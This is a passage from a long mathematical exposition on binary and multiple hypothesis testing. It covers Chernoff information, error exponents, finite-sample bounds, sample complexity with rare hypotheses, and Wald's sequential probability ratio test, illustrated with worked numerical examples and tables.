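A formula of Chernoff's gives C when the means are equal and the standard deviations differ. For standard deviations of 10 and 1, the divergences are 47.2 and 1.8, and C is 1.06. M is then a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.2, much closer in width to the narrow distribution than to the wide one.

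The same method works for counts. Harel and colleagues describe shopkeepers who learn about demand from the number of people who come in to ask about a new product. The number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent arrivals. Suppose its mean is 10 visitors a day if demand is high and 8 if it is low. The tilted distribution is again Poisson, with mean (10 − 8)/ln(10/8) = 8.96, and C is 0.056, compared with divergences of 0.231 and 0.215. *Chernoff information of exponential families* (2011) covers the general case for exponential families, which include the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions.

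The ratio D/C is close to 4 for weak signals of any distribution, as long as no rare value accounts for a large part of the evidence. When P and Q nearly coincide, ln Z(s) is close to a parabola, as it is for normal distributions. If V is the variance of one step of the running total, both divergences are close to V/2 and C is close to V/8. Chernoff proved this by showing that one can treat the log-likelihood ratio as normally distributed when the hypotheses are very close.

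The same limit connects these measures to *Fisher information*, which describes how precisely data can determine an unknown number. If P and Q differ only by a small change h in that number, and J is the Fisher information of one observation, then D is about Jh²/2 and C about Jh²/8. *On Concentration and Revisited Large Deviations Analysis of Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2011) uses this limit to check simpler lower bounds on the error rate. One of them shrinks at the right speed as the hypotheses approach each other, while a cruder one, from Azuma's inequality, can be far off.

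C is always smaller than both divergences. Since the graph of ln Z(s) bends upward, it lies above its tangents at the two ends, and at the lowest point this gives

C ≤ s · D(Q||P) and C ≤ (1 − s) · D(P||Q),

where s lies strictly between 0 and 1. Dividing each inequality by its divergence and adding the two gives C/D(Q||P) + C/D(P||Q) ≤ 1. When the two divergences are equal, C is therefore at most half of either. For the symmetric binary signal, D/C falls towards that limit of 2 as p approaches 1.

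### Why the typical posterior falls faster than the chance of a mistake

With strong signals, the posterior probability of the false hypothesis typically falls at rate 0.549, but the chance of a mistake falls at rate 0.144. These rates look contradictory, because a Bayesian observer's chance of being wrong is the posterior probability of the hypothesis they reject.

The posterior on the false hypothesis typically falls at rate D, but its mean over all records falls at rate C, like the probability of a mistake. Suppose that after some record the less probable hypothesis has posterior probability m, so that the observer errs with probability m. With probability 1 − m the false hypothesis is the less probable one and has posterior m, and with probability m it is the more probable one and has posterior 1 − m. Its average posterior is therefore (1 − m) · m + m · (1 − m) = 2m(1 − m), which lies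 between m and 2m because m is at most 1/2. Averaged over all records, the posterior on the false hypothesis is between one and two times the probability of a mistake, so the two fall at the same rate.

After 20 strong signals and even prior odds, the typical surplus of ten signals for the truth leaves the falsehood with a posterior of 0.0017%. The mean posterior on the falsehood is 1.2%, about 700 times as large. It comes from the following runs:

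| Surplus of signals for the truth | How often it occurs | Posterior on the falsehood | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 61.7% | 0.0017% or less | 0.03% |
| 6 or 8 | 28.1% | 0.14% or 0.015% | 1.5% |
| 2 or 4 | 8.8% | 10% or 1.2% | 28% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 50% | 41% |
| negative | 0.4% | 90% or more | 30% |

The runs with no surplus for the truth are 1.4% of all runs but contribute 70% of the mean. The typical runs, in the top row, contribute almost nothing to it.

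The exponents show why the balanced runs dominate. If P is true, a run with signal frequencies F has probability roughly exp(−t · D(F||P)). If F is closer to P than to Q, the posterior on Q is roughly exp(−t · (D(F||Q) − D(F||P))). The product of the two is exp(−t · D(F||Q)), which grows as F moves away from P towards Q. Runs closer to the boundary, where F is equally close to P and Q, are rarer, but the posterior on Q rises by more than enough to compensate. Beyond the boundary the posterior is already near 1, so the product shrinks as runs become rarer. The largest contribution therefore comes from runs at the boundary, which resemble a fair coin.

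Turing found that the average odds of the false hypothesis do not fall at all. This average gives even more weight to the rarest and most misleading runs.

An observer who plans to collect 20 strong signals therefore has a 0.9% chance of ending up wrong, even though the posterior probability of error will probably be a few thousandths of a percent or less once the signals are in. The 0.9% averages over all the runs that might occur, while the posterior depends only on the signals actually observed.

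### Why the prior and the payoffs drop out

The prior appears in both bounds only as a constant factor, so it does not affect the long-run rate. Suppose an observer starts at 9 to 1 against P and those odds are accurate. After 20 strong signals the probability of a mistake is 0.49%, compared with 0.89% for an observer who starts at even odds. The average rates over those 20 signals are 0.266 and 0.236, and the gap between them shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t.

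Chernoff stated his theorem without priors. An investigator chooses the threshold that minimizes β + λα, where α and β are the two error probabilities and λ is any positive weight. The minimum behaves roughly like ρᵗ, with the same ρ for every λ. For the likelihood-ratio test, −ln ρ is the Chernoff information. Chernoff added that the result does not depend on believing in prior probabilities. An investigator who minimizes some other smooth function of α and β will also end up minimizing a weighted sum in large samples, provided the function still responds to both errors when they are tiny.

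The sizes of the payoffs do not affect the rate, for a similar reason. Define *regret* as the expected loss from not taking the best action under the true hypothesis. If every mistaken action loses between 1 and 1,000 units, the regret lies between the probability of a mistake and 1,000 times that probability, and the factor of 1,000 does not change the rate. *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (Park and Lee, 2026) proves that with finitely many hypotheses and actions, the rate depends only on which actions are suboptimal under which hypotheses, not on the prior or the sizes of the losses.

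Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, notes that mistakes and losses vanish at the same rate when there are finitely many actions, but that losses may vanish faster when there are infinitely many. For example, a forecaster might announce a probability and earn the most by correctly announcing 0 or 1. The forecaster never reaches either number, so every announcement is a mistake, yet the losses fall exponentially.

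The rate changes if the loss from a mistake grows exponentially. If that loss grows by 10% per period, the expected loss with strong signals falls at rate 0.144 − ln 1.1 = 0.049. If the loss from a mistake grows by more than 15.5% per period, the expected loss rises. *Weighted Chernoff information and optimal loss exponent in context-sensitive hypothesis testing* (Kelbert and Kalimulina, 2026) treats the general case, in which each observation multiplies the loss from a mistake by a factor that depends on the observation's value. The rate is then a weighted Chernoff information, whose sum includes this factor. A prior that shrinks exponentially with t would also change the rate.

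### The whole curve of attainable error rates

An observer can trade one error rate against the other by moving the threshold on the average step from zero to some other value θ. The likeliest way to be fooled is then the tilted distribution M whose average step is θ. The probability of wrongly choosing Q falls at rate D(M||P), and the probability of wrongly choosing P falls at rate D(M||Q). Moving s from 0 to 1 traces out every best pair of rates. For the strong signal they include:

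| Share of signals for P needed to choose P | Rate for wrongly choosing Q | Rate for wrongly choosing P |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.549 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.274 | 0.054 |
| 50% | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 60% | 0.054 | 0.274 |
| 70% | 0.006 | 0.446 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.549 |

The ends of the curve give the rates in Stein's lemma. For each pair of rates on the curve, the overall probability of a mistake falls at the smaller rate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics II* shows that this smaller rate is largest where the two are equal, whatever the prior, and that its value there is the Chernoff information C.

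Moving the threshold from either end of the curve toward the middle reduces one rate by more than it raises the other. Lowering it from 75% to 70%, for example, reduces the rate for wrongly choosing P by 0.103 and raises the rate for wrongly choosing Q from zero to only 0.006. The two rates add up to 0.549 at either end, but to only 0.288 in the middle. If the tilted distributions were points on a straight line from Q to P, and the rates were their distances to the two ends, the sum would be constant. MIT OpenCourseWare compares the path to an arc between opposite points of a circle, along which the sum of the straight-line distances to the ends also varies.

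In 1974 Blahut, in *Hypothesis Testing and Information Theory*, put the trade-off into one function. If the probability of wrongly choosing Q has to fall at rate r, the best rate for the other error is

e(r) = the smallest D(M||Q) among all distributions M with D(M||P) ≤ r.

Blahut also proved that, for every r, some threshold keeps the two errors below exp(−rt) and exp(−e(r)t) after any number of periods t, and that no test can beat both rates in the long run. For example, with 100 strong signals and a threshold of 60%, the chance of wrongly choosing Q is at most 0.45%, and the chance of wrongly choosing P is at most 1.3 in 10¹².

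Several people share credit for the curve. In *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for Multinomial Distributions* (1965), Hoeffding studied tests whose tolerated error shrinks as the amount of data grows. He argued that if a test differs enough from a likelihood-ratio test, some likelihood-ratio test with no larger tolerated error is considerably more powerful against most alternatives. Imre Csiszár and Giuseppe Longo also worked on the exponents, and some authors call the result the Hoeffding-Blahut-Csiszár-Longo bound, according to *Asymptotic Error Rates in Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (2007).

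### More than two hypotheses

If the observer has to pick one of several hypotheses, the best exponential rate at which the error probability can shrink is the smallest Chernoff information between any two of them. The observer errs only if some false hypothesis ends up at least as probable as the true one. The sum of this risk over all pairs has a fixed number of exponentially small terms, so the term that shrinks most slowly sets the rate. No rule can do better, because even if the observer knew that the truth was one of the two hardest hypotheses to separate, the error probability would shrink no faster.

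Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, and a doctor can repeat a test independently. The test comes back positive 25% of the time with disease A, 70% with B and 75% with C. The Chernoff information between B and C is only 0.0016, so the doctor's chance of naming the wrong disease falls exponentially at that rate per test, even though A is easy to tell from the other two.

If B and C call for the same treatment, the doctor doesn't need to tell them apart. A and B, the harder of the remaining pairs to distinguish, then set the rate. Their Chernoff information is 0.114, so the chance of choosing the wrong treatment falls about 70 times as fast as the chance of naming the wrong disease.

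Park and Lee's theorem covers every pattern of this kind. They call a set of hypotheses *incompatible* if no single action is best for all of them. The rate is the smallest Chernoff information among incompatible sets that contain no smaller incompatible set. When such a set has more than two members, the sum in Z is of weighted geometric means of all their probabilities, and the minimum is over all ways of dividing the weight among them.

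Larger sets of hypotheses matter when the observer only has to avoid one bad option. Suppose one of three roads is mined and a traveler needs a safe one. In each period a detector points to the mined road with probability ½ and to each of the others with probability ¼. If the mined road is known to be one of two, the third is safe. No road is safe under all three possibilities, so only the full set is incompatible, and its Chernoff information is 0.057. If the traveler takes the road the detector has pointed to least often, the chance of taking the mined road falls at that rate. The chance of misidentifying the mined road falls more slowly, at 0.044, the Chernoff information of any pair.

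Drawing up a shortlist is a problem between these two tasks. Park and Lee show that when the observer may name m candidates and errs only if the truth is not among them, the hardest group of m + 1 hypotheses sets the rate. They leave open the quantum version, in which each hypothesis is a state of a physical system and the observer also chooses how to measure it. In the quantum setting, the hardest pair again sets the rate for picking out the true state, but nobody has found a general formula, computable from a single copy of the system, for the rate of ruling out a false one.

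## How many observations a given error probability requires

An observer who accepts a probability δ of a mistake can estimate how many observations t are needed from the Chernoff information C. The probability of a mistake falls roughly like exp(−Ct), and setting this equal to δ gives t = ln(1/δ)/C. For a 1% chance of a mistake, the estimate is 32 strong signals or about 3,680 weak ones. With even prior odds, 19 strong signals or about 2,160 weak ones are enough. The estimate is too high because it leaves out the factors that multiply the exponential, which still matter at practical sample sizes.

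### Counting the mistakes directly

Suppose an observer with even prior odds sides with the majority of eleven strong signals, each of which is misleading with probability 0.25. The observer errs if six or more are misleading. A particular sequence with j misleading signals has probability 0.25^j × 0.75^(11−j). There are 462 sequences with exactly six misleading signals, 330 with seven, 165 with eight, and 67 with nine or more. Their total probabilities are 2.68%, 0.64%, 0.11% and 0.01%, so the chance of error is 3.4%. The Chernoff bound for even priors is ½ × 0.866¹¹ = 10.3%, about three times as high.

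For the weak signal, the sum has too many terms to compute by hand, but a normal approximation is accurate. Among t weak signals, the number pointing to the truth has mean 0.525t and standard deviation √(t × 0.525 × 0.475) = 0.4994√t. Most signals point to the wrong hypothesis if this number falls below t/2, which is 0.025t, or 0.05006√t standard deviations, below the mean. A normal variable falls more than 2.326 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time, so an error probability of 1% requires √t = 2.326/0.05006 = 46.5, or t of about 2,160.

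| Accepted chance of a mistake | Strong signals, ln(1/δ)/C | Strong signals needed | Weak signals, ln(1/δ)/C | Weak signals needed (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 7 | 1,840 | 660 |
| 1% | 32 | 19 | 3,680 | 2,160 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 33 | 5,520 | 3,810 |
| 1 in a million | 96 | 79 | 11,040 | 9,020 |

The estimate from C overstates the number of observations needed, because exp(−Ct) is an upper bound on the error probability. The estimate is more than twice the number needed for an error probability of 10%, and about a fifth too high for one in a million.

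### The missing factor of 1/√t

Most of the gap comes from a factor of order 1/√t in the probability of a mistake. With even priors, that probability is half the sum of min(P(r), Q(r)) over all records r. Let S be the running total of evidence in a record. Then

min(P(r), Q(r)) = √(P(r) · Q(r)) · exp(−|S|/2).

If the best s in the Chernoff information is ½, as it is for both example signals, √(P(r) · Q(r)) equals exp(−Ct) · M(r), where M is the tilted distribution halfway between P and Q. Therefore

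probability of a mistake = ½ · exp(−Ct) · (the average under M of exp(−|S|/2)).

Under M the total S has no drift, and its standard deviation grows in proportion to √t. The term exp(−|S|/2) is tiny unless S ends within a few nats of zero, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. If v is the standard deviation of one step under M and the steps vary continuously, the average of exp(−|S|/2) is close to 4/(v√(2πt)), because the area under exp(−|x|/2) is 4.

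For normal distributions with means δ standard deviations apart, v = δ, and the probability of a mistake is close to

(2/(δ√(2πt))) · exp(−δ²t/8),

which is the formula in *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026). If the means are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, an observer needs about 2,165 readings for a 1% error. At that point the exponential alone is 6.7% and the factor in front is 0.17, so the formula gives 1.15%.

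Signals with few possible values move the total in jumps, which changes the constant. For an odd number of strong signals, the factor is about 0.69/√t. This gives an error probability of 4.3% after 11 signals and 1.03% after 19, compared with true values of 3.4% and 0.89%. The statisticians Bahadur and Ranga Rao worked out factors of this kind for general sums of independent variables in 1960. *Evaluation of Error Probability of Classification* (2019) uses a matching lower bound, a constant times exp(−Ct)/√t for large t, so the 1/√t factor is a property of the problem rather than of the approximation.

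### Strassen's correction to Stein's lemma

When the observer fixes a tolerance for one error, relying on the exponent alone can lead to too few observations. Suppose an observer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly choosing Q but only a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly choosing P. The estimate from Stein's lemma is ln(1,000,000)/D, or 26 strong signals. If the decision rule can't use a coin toss, the observer needs at least 36 signals and chooses P when at least 23 of them point to P.

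The reason is that the evidence fluctuates when P is true. Let V be the variance of one step of the running total under P, and let Φ⁻¹(ε) be the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability ε. This is −1.645 for ε = 5%, zero for 50% and 1.645 for 95%. In 1962 Volker Strassen gave the expansion

ln β(t) = −tD − √(tV) · Φ⁻¹(ε) − ½ ln t + (a bounded term),

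where β(t) is the smallest achievable chance of wrongly choosing P.

*Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) derives the terms one at a time. To reject P wrongly with probability ε, the observer must set the threshold so that a fraction ε of the totals fall below it when P is true. By the central limit theorem, this threshold is near tD + √(tV) · Φ⁻¹(ε). By the change of measure behind Stein's lemma, the chance of wrongly choosing P is the average of exp(−S) under P, with records below the threshold counted as zero. Almost all of this average comes from records whose totals are within a few nats above the threshold. Only about one record in √t falls in that range, which produces the −½ ln t.

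For 100 strong signals, where √(tV) is 9.51, the correction closes most of the gap between Stein's exponent and the exact values already shown:

| Tolerated chance of wrongly choosing Q | exp(−tD) | With Strassen's terms | Exact, without a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 95% | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻³² | 8.0 × 10⁻³³ |

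Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024) report in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* that later authors questioned the rigor of Strassen's proof. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú have since proved a stronger version of his result, with explicit limits on the bounded term at finite sample sizes.

Strassen's formula still fails when the tolerance is very small. Lungu and Kontoyiannis took 50 signals that come up 1 with probability 0.6 under P and 0.25 under Q, and set the tolerance at 0.006%. The smallest achievable value of the other error is then 9.8%, but Stein's exponent gives one in a million and Strassen's terms give 84, which is impossible for a probability. For this case they recommend an exponential term with Hoeffding's exponent, which applies when both errors shrink exponentially, multiplied by a power of t. This gives 8.3%. At a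 tolerance of 1.6%, the true value is 0.1%, Strassen's terms give 1.1%, and Lungu and Kontoyiannis's approximation gives 0.2%.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

Approximations are inexact, so an observer who wants a guarantee needs inequalities that hold for every t. The Chernoff bound gives an upper bound on the error probability. The natural starting point for a lower bound is the *total variation distance* TV(P,Q), the largest difference between an event's probabilities under P and under Q.

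By Le Cam's identity, the smallest possible sum of a test's two error probabilities is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between P and Q. Let A be the set of records after which a test chooses Q. The sum of its error probabilities is P(A) + 1 − Q(A) = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)). The difference Q(A) − P(A) is at most TV, and it equals TV when A is the set of records more probable under Q than under P.

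One strong signal has a total variation of 0.5, and five together have 0.793, which leaves a 10.4% chance of error under each hypothesis. But the total variation of one signal does not determine the total variation of several. For example, a blood test that finds a parasite in 5% of samples from an infected person and never in samples from anyone else has a total variation of 0.05, the same as the weak signal's. At even prior odds, an observer who diagnoses an infection only after a positive sample errs with probability ½ × 0.95ᵗ after t samples, which falls below 1% at 77 samples. Reaching the same error probability with the weak signal takes about 2,160 observations.

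**Hellinger distance.** The *squared Hellinger distance* is

H² = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² = 1 − ρ, where ρ = Σ √(P(x) · Q(x)).

The overlap ρ is Z(½) from the Chernoff information, and for t independent observations it is simply ρᵗ. It limits the error on both sides. With even priors,

¼ρ²ᵗ ≤ probability of a mistake ≤ ½ρᵗ.

The upper bound is the Chernoff bound with s = ½. For the lower bound, write √(P(r) · Q(r)) as the square root of the smaller probability times the square root of the larger. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

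ρᵗ ≤ √(Σ min(P(r), Q(r)) · Σ max(P(r), Q(r))).

The two sums add up to 2, so the second is at most 2 and the first is at least ρ²ᵗ/2. The probability of a mistake is half the first sum.

*The risk of simple binary hypothesis testing*, a chapter in the plan for a project on computer-checked proofs, derives a similar bound in a different way. It treats the observer's verdict as a summary of the data and applies the data-processing inequality, which shows that the square roots of the two error probabilities add up to at least ρᵗ.

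**The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality.** The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives a cruder lower bound that is often easier to calculate:

sum of the two error probabilities ≥ ½ · exp(−t · D(P||Q)).

Since ρ is the average under P of exp(−ℓ/2), where ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio, Jensen's inequality gives ρ ≥ exp(−D/2). Inserting this into Σ min ≥ ρ²ᵗ/2 proves the claim. By symmetry the claim also holds with D(Q||P), so it holds with the smaller of the two divergences.

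For a 1% chance of a mistake at even priors, these inequalities bracket the true requirement:

| | Strong signals | Weak signals |
|---|---|---|
| Bretagnolle-Huber: at least | 6 | 644 |
| Hellinger: at least | 12 | 1,286 |
| Actually needed | 19 | about 2,160 |
| Hellinger or Chernoff: never more than | 28 | 3,126 |

Researchers use the lower bounds mostly to prove that a problem needs many samples. They show that an algorithm that solved it from few samples could also tell apart two distributions that few samples cannot separate. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (2026) builds lower bounds with an inequality related to Bretagnolle-Huber. If a test keeps both errors at or below δ, with δ at most ¼, the divergence between the two distributions of the whole data set must be at least ½ ln(1/(2δ)). For δ = 1% this minimum is 1.96 nats, compared with 3.22 from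 Bretagnolle-Huber. The looser bound is good enough when only the order of magnitude matters.

### One over the squared Hellinger distance

The two Hellinger bounds place the required number of observations between

ln(1/(4δ))/(−2 ln ρ) and ln(1/(2δ))/(−ln ρ).

When the hypotheses are fairly close, −ln ρ is close to H². For example, if H² is at most 1/8, −ln ρ exceeds H² by less than 7%. The required number of observations for a fixed, moderate error probability is therefore of order 1/H².

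| Source | 1/H² | Needed for a 1% error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 7.5 | 19 | 2.5 |
| Parasite test | 39.5 | 77 | 1.9 |
| Weak signal | 800 | 2,160 | 2.7 |

The required numbers of observations differ by a factor of more than 100, while the ratios stay between 1.9 and 2.7. Neither total variation nor the Kullback-Leibler divergence could replace H², because the parasite test and the weak signal have the same total variation, and the parasite test's divergence is infinite in one order even though 76 observations still leave more than a 1% chance of a mistake.

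### When one hypothesis is rare

The *sample complexity* is the smallest number of observations that achieves a given error probability δ. With even priors, it is ln(1/δ)/C up to a constant factor. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) shows that this estimate breaks down when one hypothesis has a much lower prior probability than the other.

Their example uses blood tests. Suppose one person in 1,000 has an infection. A doctor who always says "healthy" is wrong 0.1% of the time, and wants to cut that rate to a twentieth of its value, or one in 20,000.

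- *Parasite test.* Samples from infected people show the parasite 5% of the time, and other samples never do. The doctor diagnoses an infection after any positive sample and misses it with probability 0.95ᵗ, so 59 samples are enough.
- *Antibody test.* Samples from healthy people show an antibody 5% of the time, and samples from infected people never do. The doctor now needs 194 samples.

The Hellinger distance and the Chernoff information C are the same for both tests, so ln(1/δ)/C gives 194 observations for each. That is more than three times the number the parasite test needs, and the overestimate grows as the infection becomes rarer.

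The antibody test is slow because the doctor starts out almost sure that the person is healthy. A positive sample proves that the person is healthy, which the doctor would have guessed anyway. A run of negative samples makes infection more plausible, but health remains the better guess for the first 134 samples. Until then, the doctor makes the same diagnosis whatever the results, so the chance of a mistake stays at exactly 0.1%. It then falls quickly, to a quarter of that after 162 samples.

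Pensia and colleagues found a formula, correct up to constant factors, for every prior π of the rarer hypothesis and every target δ up to π/4, provided that a couple of observations do not already settle the matter. It has three ranges:

- If δ is at most π², the prior no longer matters much, and the answer is of order ln(1/δ)/H². At one in a million, the two blood tests need 135 and 270 samples.
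- If δ lies between π/100 and π/4, the answer is of order (uncertainty at the start)/(information in one observation). Uncertainty here is the entropy of the prior, 0.0079 nats for a one-in-1,000 infection. The first parasite sample reduces it by 0.000347 nats on average and the first antibody sample by only 0.000051. Dividing gives 23 and 154, against the true 59 and 194.
- In between, the observer can split the data into batches, run a cruder test on each and take the majority verdict. No other method saves more than a constant factor.

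The same formula applies to an observer who has no priors but sets different limits on the two errors. The hypothesis with the stricter limit is treated as the more probable one. Suppose an observer may wrongly reject P at most 0.1% of the time and Q at most 10% of the time. The number of observations needed is of the same order as for someone who considers P about 100 times as likely as Q and wants an overall error of about 0.1%.

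The Hellinger distance H alone does not determine how many observations a small improvement on guessing requires. Reducing the error from 50% to 40% with even prior odds takes about 26 weak signals or 5 parasite samples, which are 1.2% and 6% of the numbers needed for a 1% error. Pensia and colleagues showed that for an improvement by a small fraction γ, the requirement can lie anywhere between the orders γ²/H² and γ/H². With unequal priors, as for the antibody test, even the smallest improvement can require nearly as many observations as a large one.

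### A single formula, and observers who send summaries

Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, replaced the three ranges with one expression. Let π be the prior of the rarer hypothesis P, let δ be at most π/16, and set

s = ln((1 − π)/δ) / (ln(π/δ) + ln((1 − π)/δ)),

n₀ = s · ln(π/δ) / (−ln Z(s)).

The number of observations needed lies between n₀/2 and 2n₀, with both bounds rounded up. Rounding up n₀ itself gives the exact requirement for the parasite test, where s is 0.77 and n₀ is 58.4, and for the antibody test, where n₀ is 193.1. For strong signals with even priors and a 1% error probability, n₀ is 13.6, so the range is 7 to 28, and the exact requirement is 19.

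The Chernoff bound proves the upper limit. The lower limit rests on a new inequality,

probability of a mistake ≥ ¼ · π^s · (1 − π)^(1−s) · Z(s)²ᵗ,

which at even priors has the same exponent as the Hellinger lower bound. To prove it, Kazemi and colleagues reduce the data to the observer's verdict, which can only increase the overlap, and then find the largest overlap that two distributions of a yes-or-no verdict can have for a given error. Because Z(s)²ᵗ is a product over observations, the bound is easy to evaluate for any t. Older lower bounds such as Fano's inequality lack this property.

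Kazemi and colleagues apply the inequality to data that nobody sees in full. Each of many sensors makes one observation and sends a central office a message that can take only k values. They proved that letting each sensor choose how to summarize its observation after reading the earlier messages reduces the number of sensors needed by at most a factor of about four, compared with giving every sensor the same rule. If n observations suffice with full data, then for hypotheses that are reasonably close together the number of sensors needed is at most a constant times n · max(1, (ln n)/k). Even yes-or-no messages therefore raise the requirement by at most a factor of order ln n.

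### Proofs that a computer can check

*Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* is a project to write definitions and theorems of this kind in the proof checker Lean. It covers the Kullback-Leibler divergence, total variation and related measures, the data-processing inequality, and bounds on the errors of tests. A companion document gives the mathematics in ordinary notation, including the sample-size bounds above. According to this document, only the statements written in Lean carry a formal guarantee. Several of the document's proofs are unfinished, including some about sequential tests.

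The developers no longer maintain the original repository. The package page of *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* refers users to Statlib, a broader statistics library that now includes the code. Reservoir (2026), the index of Lean packages, lists a November 22, 2026 build of Statlib 0.1.0 that compiles with a recent release candidate of Lean.

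## Observers who choose when to stop and what to observe

An observer who checks the running total after every signal can stop early when the evidence is clear and carry on when it is not, instead of collecting a number of observations fixed in advance. With the weak signal and a 1% chance of a mistake, this cuts the average number of observations from about 2,160 to about 900.

### The test and its two boundaries

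The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) sets two boundaries, b above zero and −a below it. S is again the running total without the prior.

1. Start with S = 0.
2. Observe a signal x and add ln(P(x)/Q(x)) to S.
3. If S is at least b, stop and choose P. If S is at most −a, stop and choose Q.
4. Otherwise return to step 2.

Wald designed the test in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019). The walk eventually crosses a boundary. For some large enough m, the steps in every block of m periods have a fixed positive chance of carrying S across the whole gap between the boundaries, so the probability that the test is still running shrinks exponentially.

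The boundaries control the errors directly. Let α be the chance of choosing Q when P is true, and β the chance of choosing P when Q is true. Every record that ends at the upper boundary is at least e^b times as probable under P as under Q. Adding up all these records gives 1 − α ≥ e^b · β. The same argument works at the lower boundary, so

β ≤ (1 − α) · e^(−b) and α ≤ (1 − β) · e^(−a).

Setting both a and b to ln 100 = 4.605 keeps each error below 1%, whatever the distribution of the signals. If the total always lands exactly on a boundary, the inequalities become equalities, and solving them gives

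b = ln((1 − α)/β) and a = ln((1 − β)/α).

For errors of 1% each, both boundaries are then ln 99 = 4.595. The test can land exactly on a boundary when every step has the same size and each boundary is a whole number of steps (lecture notes, *The sequential probability ratio test*, 2003). For the weak signal, the test reduces to counting. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025) describe it in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* for a coin that lands heads slightly more or slightly less than half the time. The observer stops when the difference between heads and tails reaches a fixed number c, and chooses the side that is ahead. Since 4.595/0.1001 is 45.9, the observer needs a surplus of 46 weak signals. The chance of a mistake is then 1/(1 + 1.105⁴⁶), or 0.99%.

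### How long the test takes

*Wald's identity* gives the average duration. If τ is the number of observations at which the test stops, then

average of S at stopping = (average of τ) × (average step).

This is true because step j contributes to the final total only if the test is still running after j − 1 observations, which depends only on the earlier signals. Step j is independent of those signals, so its average contribution is the average step times the probability that the test reaches step j. Summing these probabilities over j gives the average of τ.

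When the test stops, the surplus of weak signals favoring the true hypothesis is 46 with probability 0.9901 and −46 with probability 0.0099, an average of 45.1. Each signal adds 0.05 to the surplus on average, so the test takes 45.1/0.05 = 902 observations on average.

| Accepted chance of a mistake | Surplus at which to stop | Average number of weak signals | Fixed-sample test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
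| 10% | 22 | 352 | 660 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 46 | 902 | 2,160 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1,397 | 3,810 | 2.7 |
| 1 in a million | 139 | 2,780 | 9,020 | 3.2 |

For a tiny error probability δ, the sequential test takes about ln(1/δ)/D observations and the fixed-sample test about ln(1/δ)/C, where C is the Chernoff information. As δ shrinks, the ratio of the second number to the first rises toward D/C, which is 4 for the weak signal and 3.82 for the strong one. The rise is slow because the fixed-sample error includes a factor of order 1/√t, which reduces the number of observations that test needs at practical sample sizes.

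The number of observations varies widely around the average. When the test stops at a surplus of 46, half of all runs end within about 750 observations, but about 4% are still going after 2,160. The test is also slower when neither hypothesis is true. If the signals come from a fair coin, it takes 46² = 2,116 observations on average, almost as many as the fixed-sample test.

When steps are large, the total can jump well past a boundary. This *overshoot* makes the error probabilities smaller than the boundaries guarantee. Suppose the operator of the leak detector sounds the alarm at the first ring and declares the plant safe after 66 silent periods. This is an SPRT whose upper boundary can lie anywhere up to 4.66 nats. A boundary of 4.66 guarantees a false-alarm probability below 1%, but the actual probability is 66 in a million, since a single ring adds 11.5 nats. The error probabilities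 are the same as for an operator who always watches for 66 periods, but a leak now takes only 10 periods to detect on average. If there is no leak, the operator still needs the full 66 periods, because only a long silence is strong enough evidence of that.

### No test is faster on average

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that an SPRT needs no more observations on average, whether P or Q is true, than any other test whose two error probabilities are no larger than the SPRT's. The 2003 lecture notes call this unexpectedly strong, since one might expect some other test to need fewer observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other.

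If there is no overshoot, the data-processing inequality gives a short proof. By Wald's identity, the record of a sequential test carries D(P||Q) nats times the average duration when P is true. The verdict is a summary of that record, so it cannot carry more. Hence

average duration under P ≥ [(1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/β) + α · ln(α/(1 − β))] / D(P||Q),

and the same holds with P and Q exchanged. For weak signals and errors of 1%, the right side is 900. An SPRT that lands exactly on its boundaries attains the bound, because its verdict reveals the final total and therefore loses no evidence. A rival with smaller errors faces a higher bound.

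In his first argument for the test's efficiency, Wald ignored overshoot, which breaks this equality. The full proof assigns a penalty to each observation and each mistake, then shows that another observation is worth its penalty only while the total lies between two boundaries. Pabbaraju and colleagues found an elementary proof for the coin. They represent each rule as a coloring of a grid of heads and tails, with one color for each verdict and one for continuing. They replace the rule with the counting test beyond some distant number of tosses, then work back towards the start one toss at a time, adding and erasing stopping points. None of these changes increases the weighted sum of errors and tosses, and the result is the counting test.

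### Both divergences at once

With a fixed number of observations, pushing one error rate up to its Kullback-Leibler divergence forces the other down to zero. A sequential observer gets both. Set the boundaries at b = t · D(P||Q) and a = t · D(Q||P), for some large t. When P is true, the total climbs by D(P||Q) per period and reaches b after about t periods. When Q is true, it falls by D(Q||P) per period and reaches −a after about the same time. The errors satisfy

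β ≤ exp(−t · D(P||Q)) and α ≤ exp(−t · D(Q||P)).

With strong signals, both errors therefore fall at rate 0.549 per period of average duration. A fixed-sample test with equal errors reaches only 0.144.

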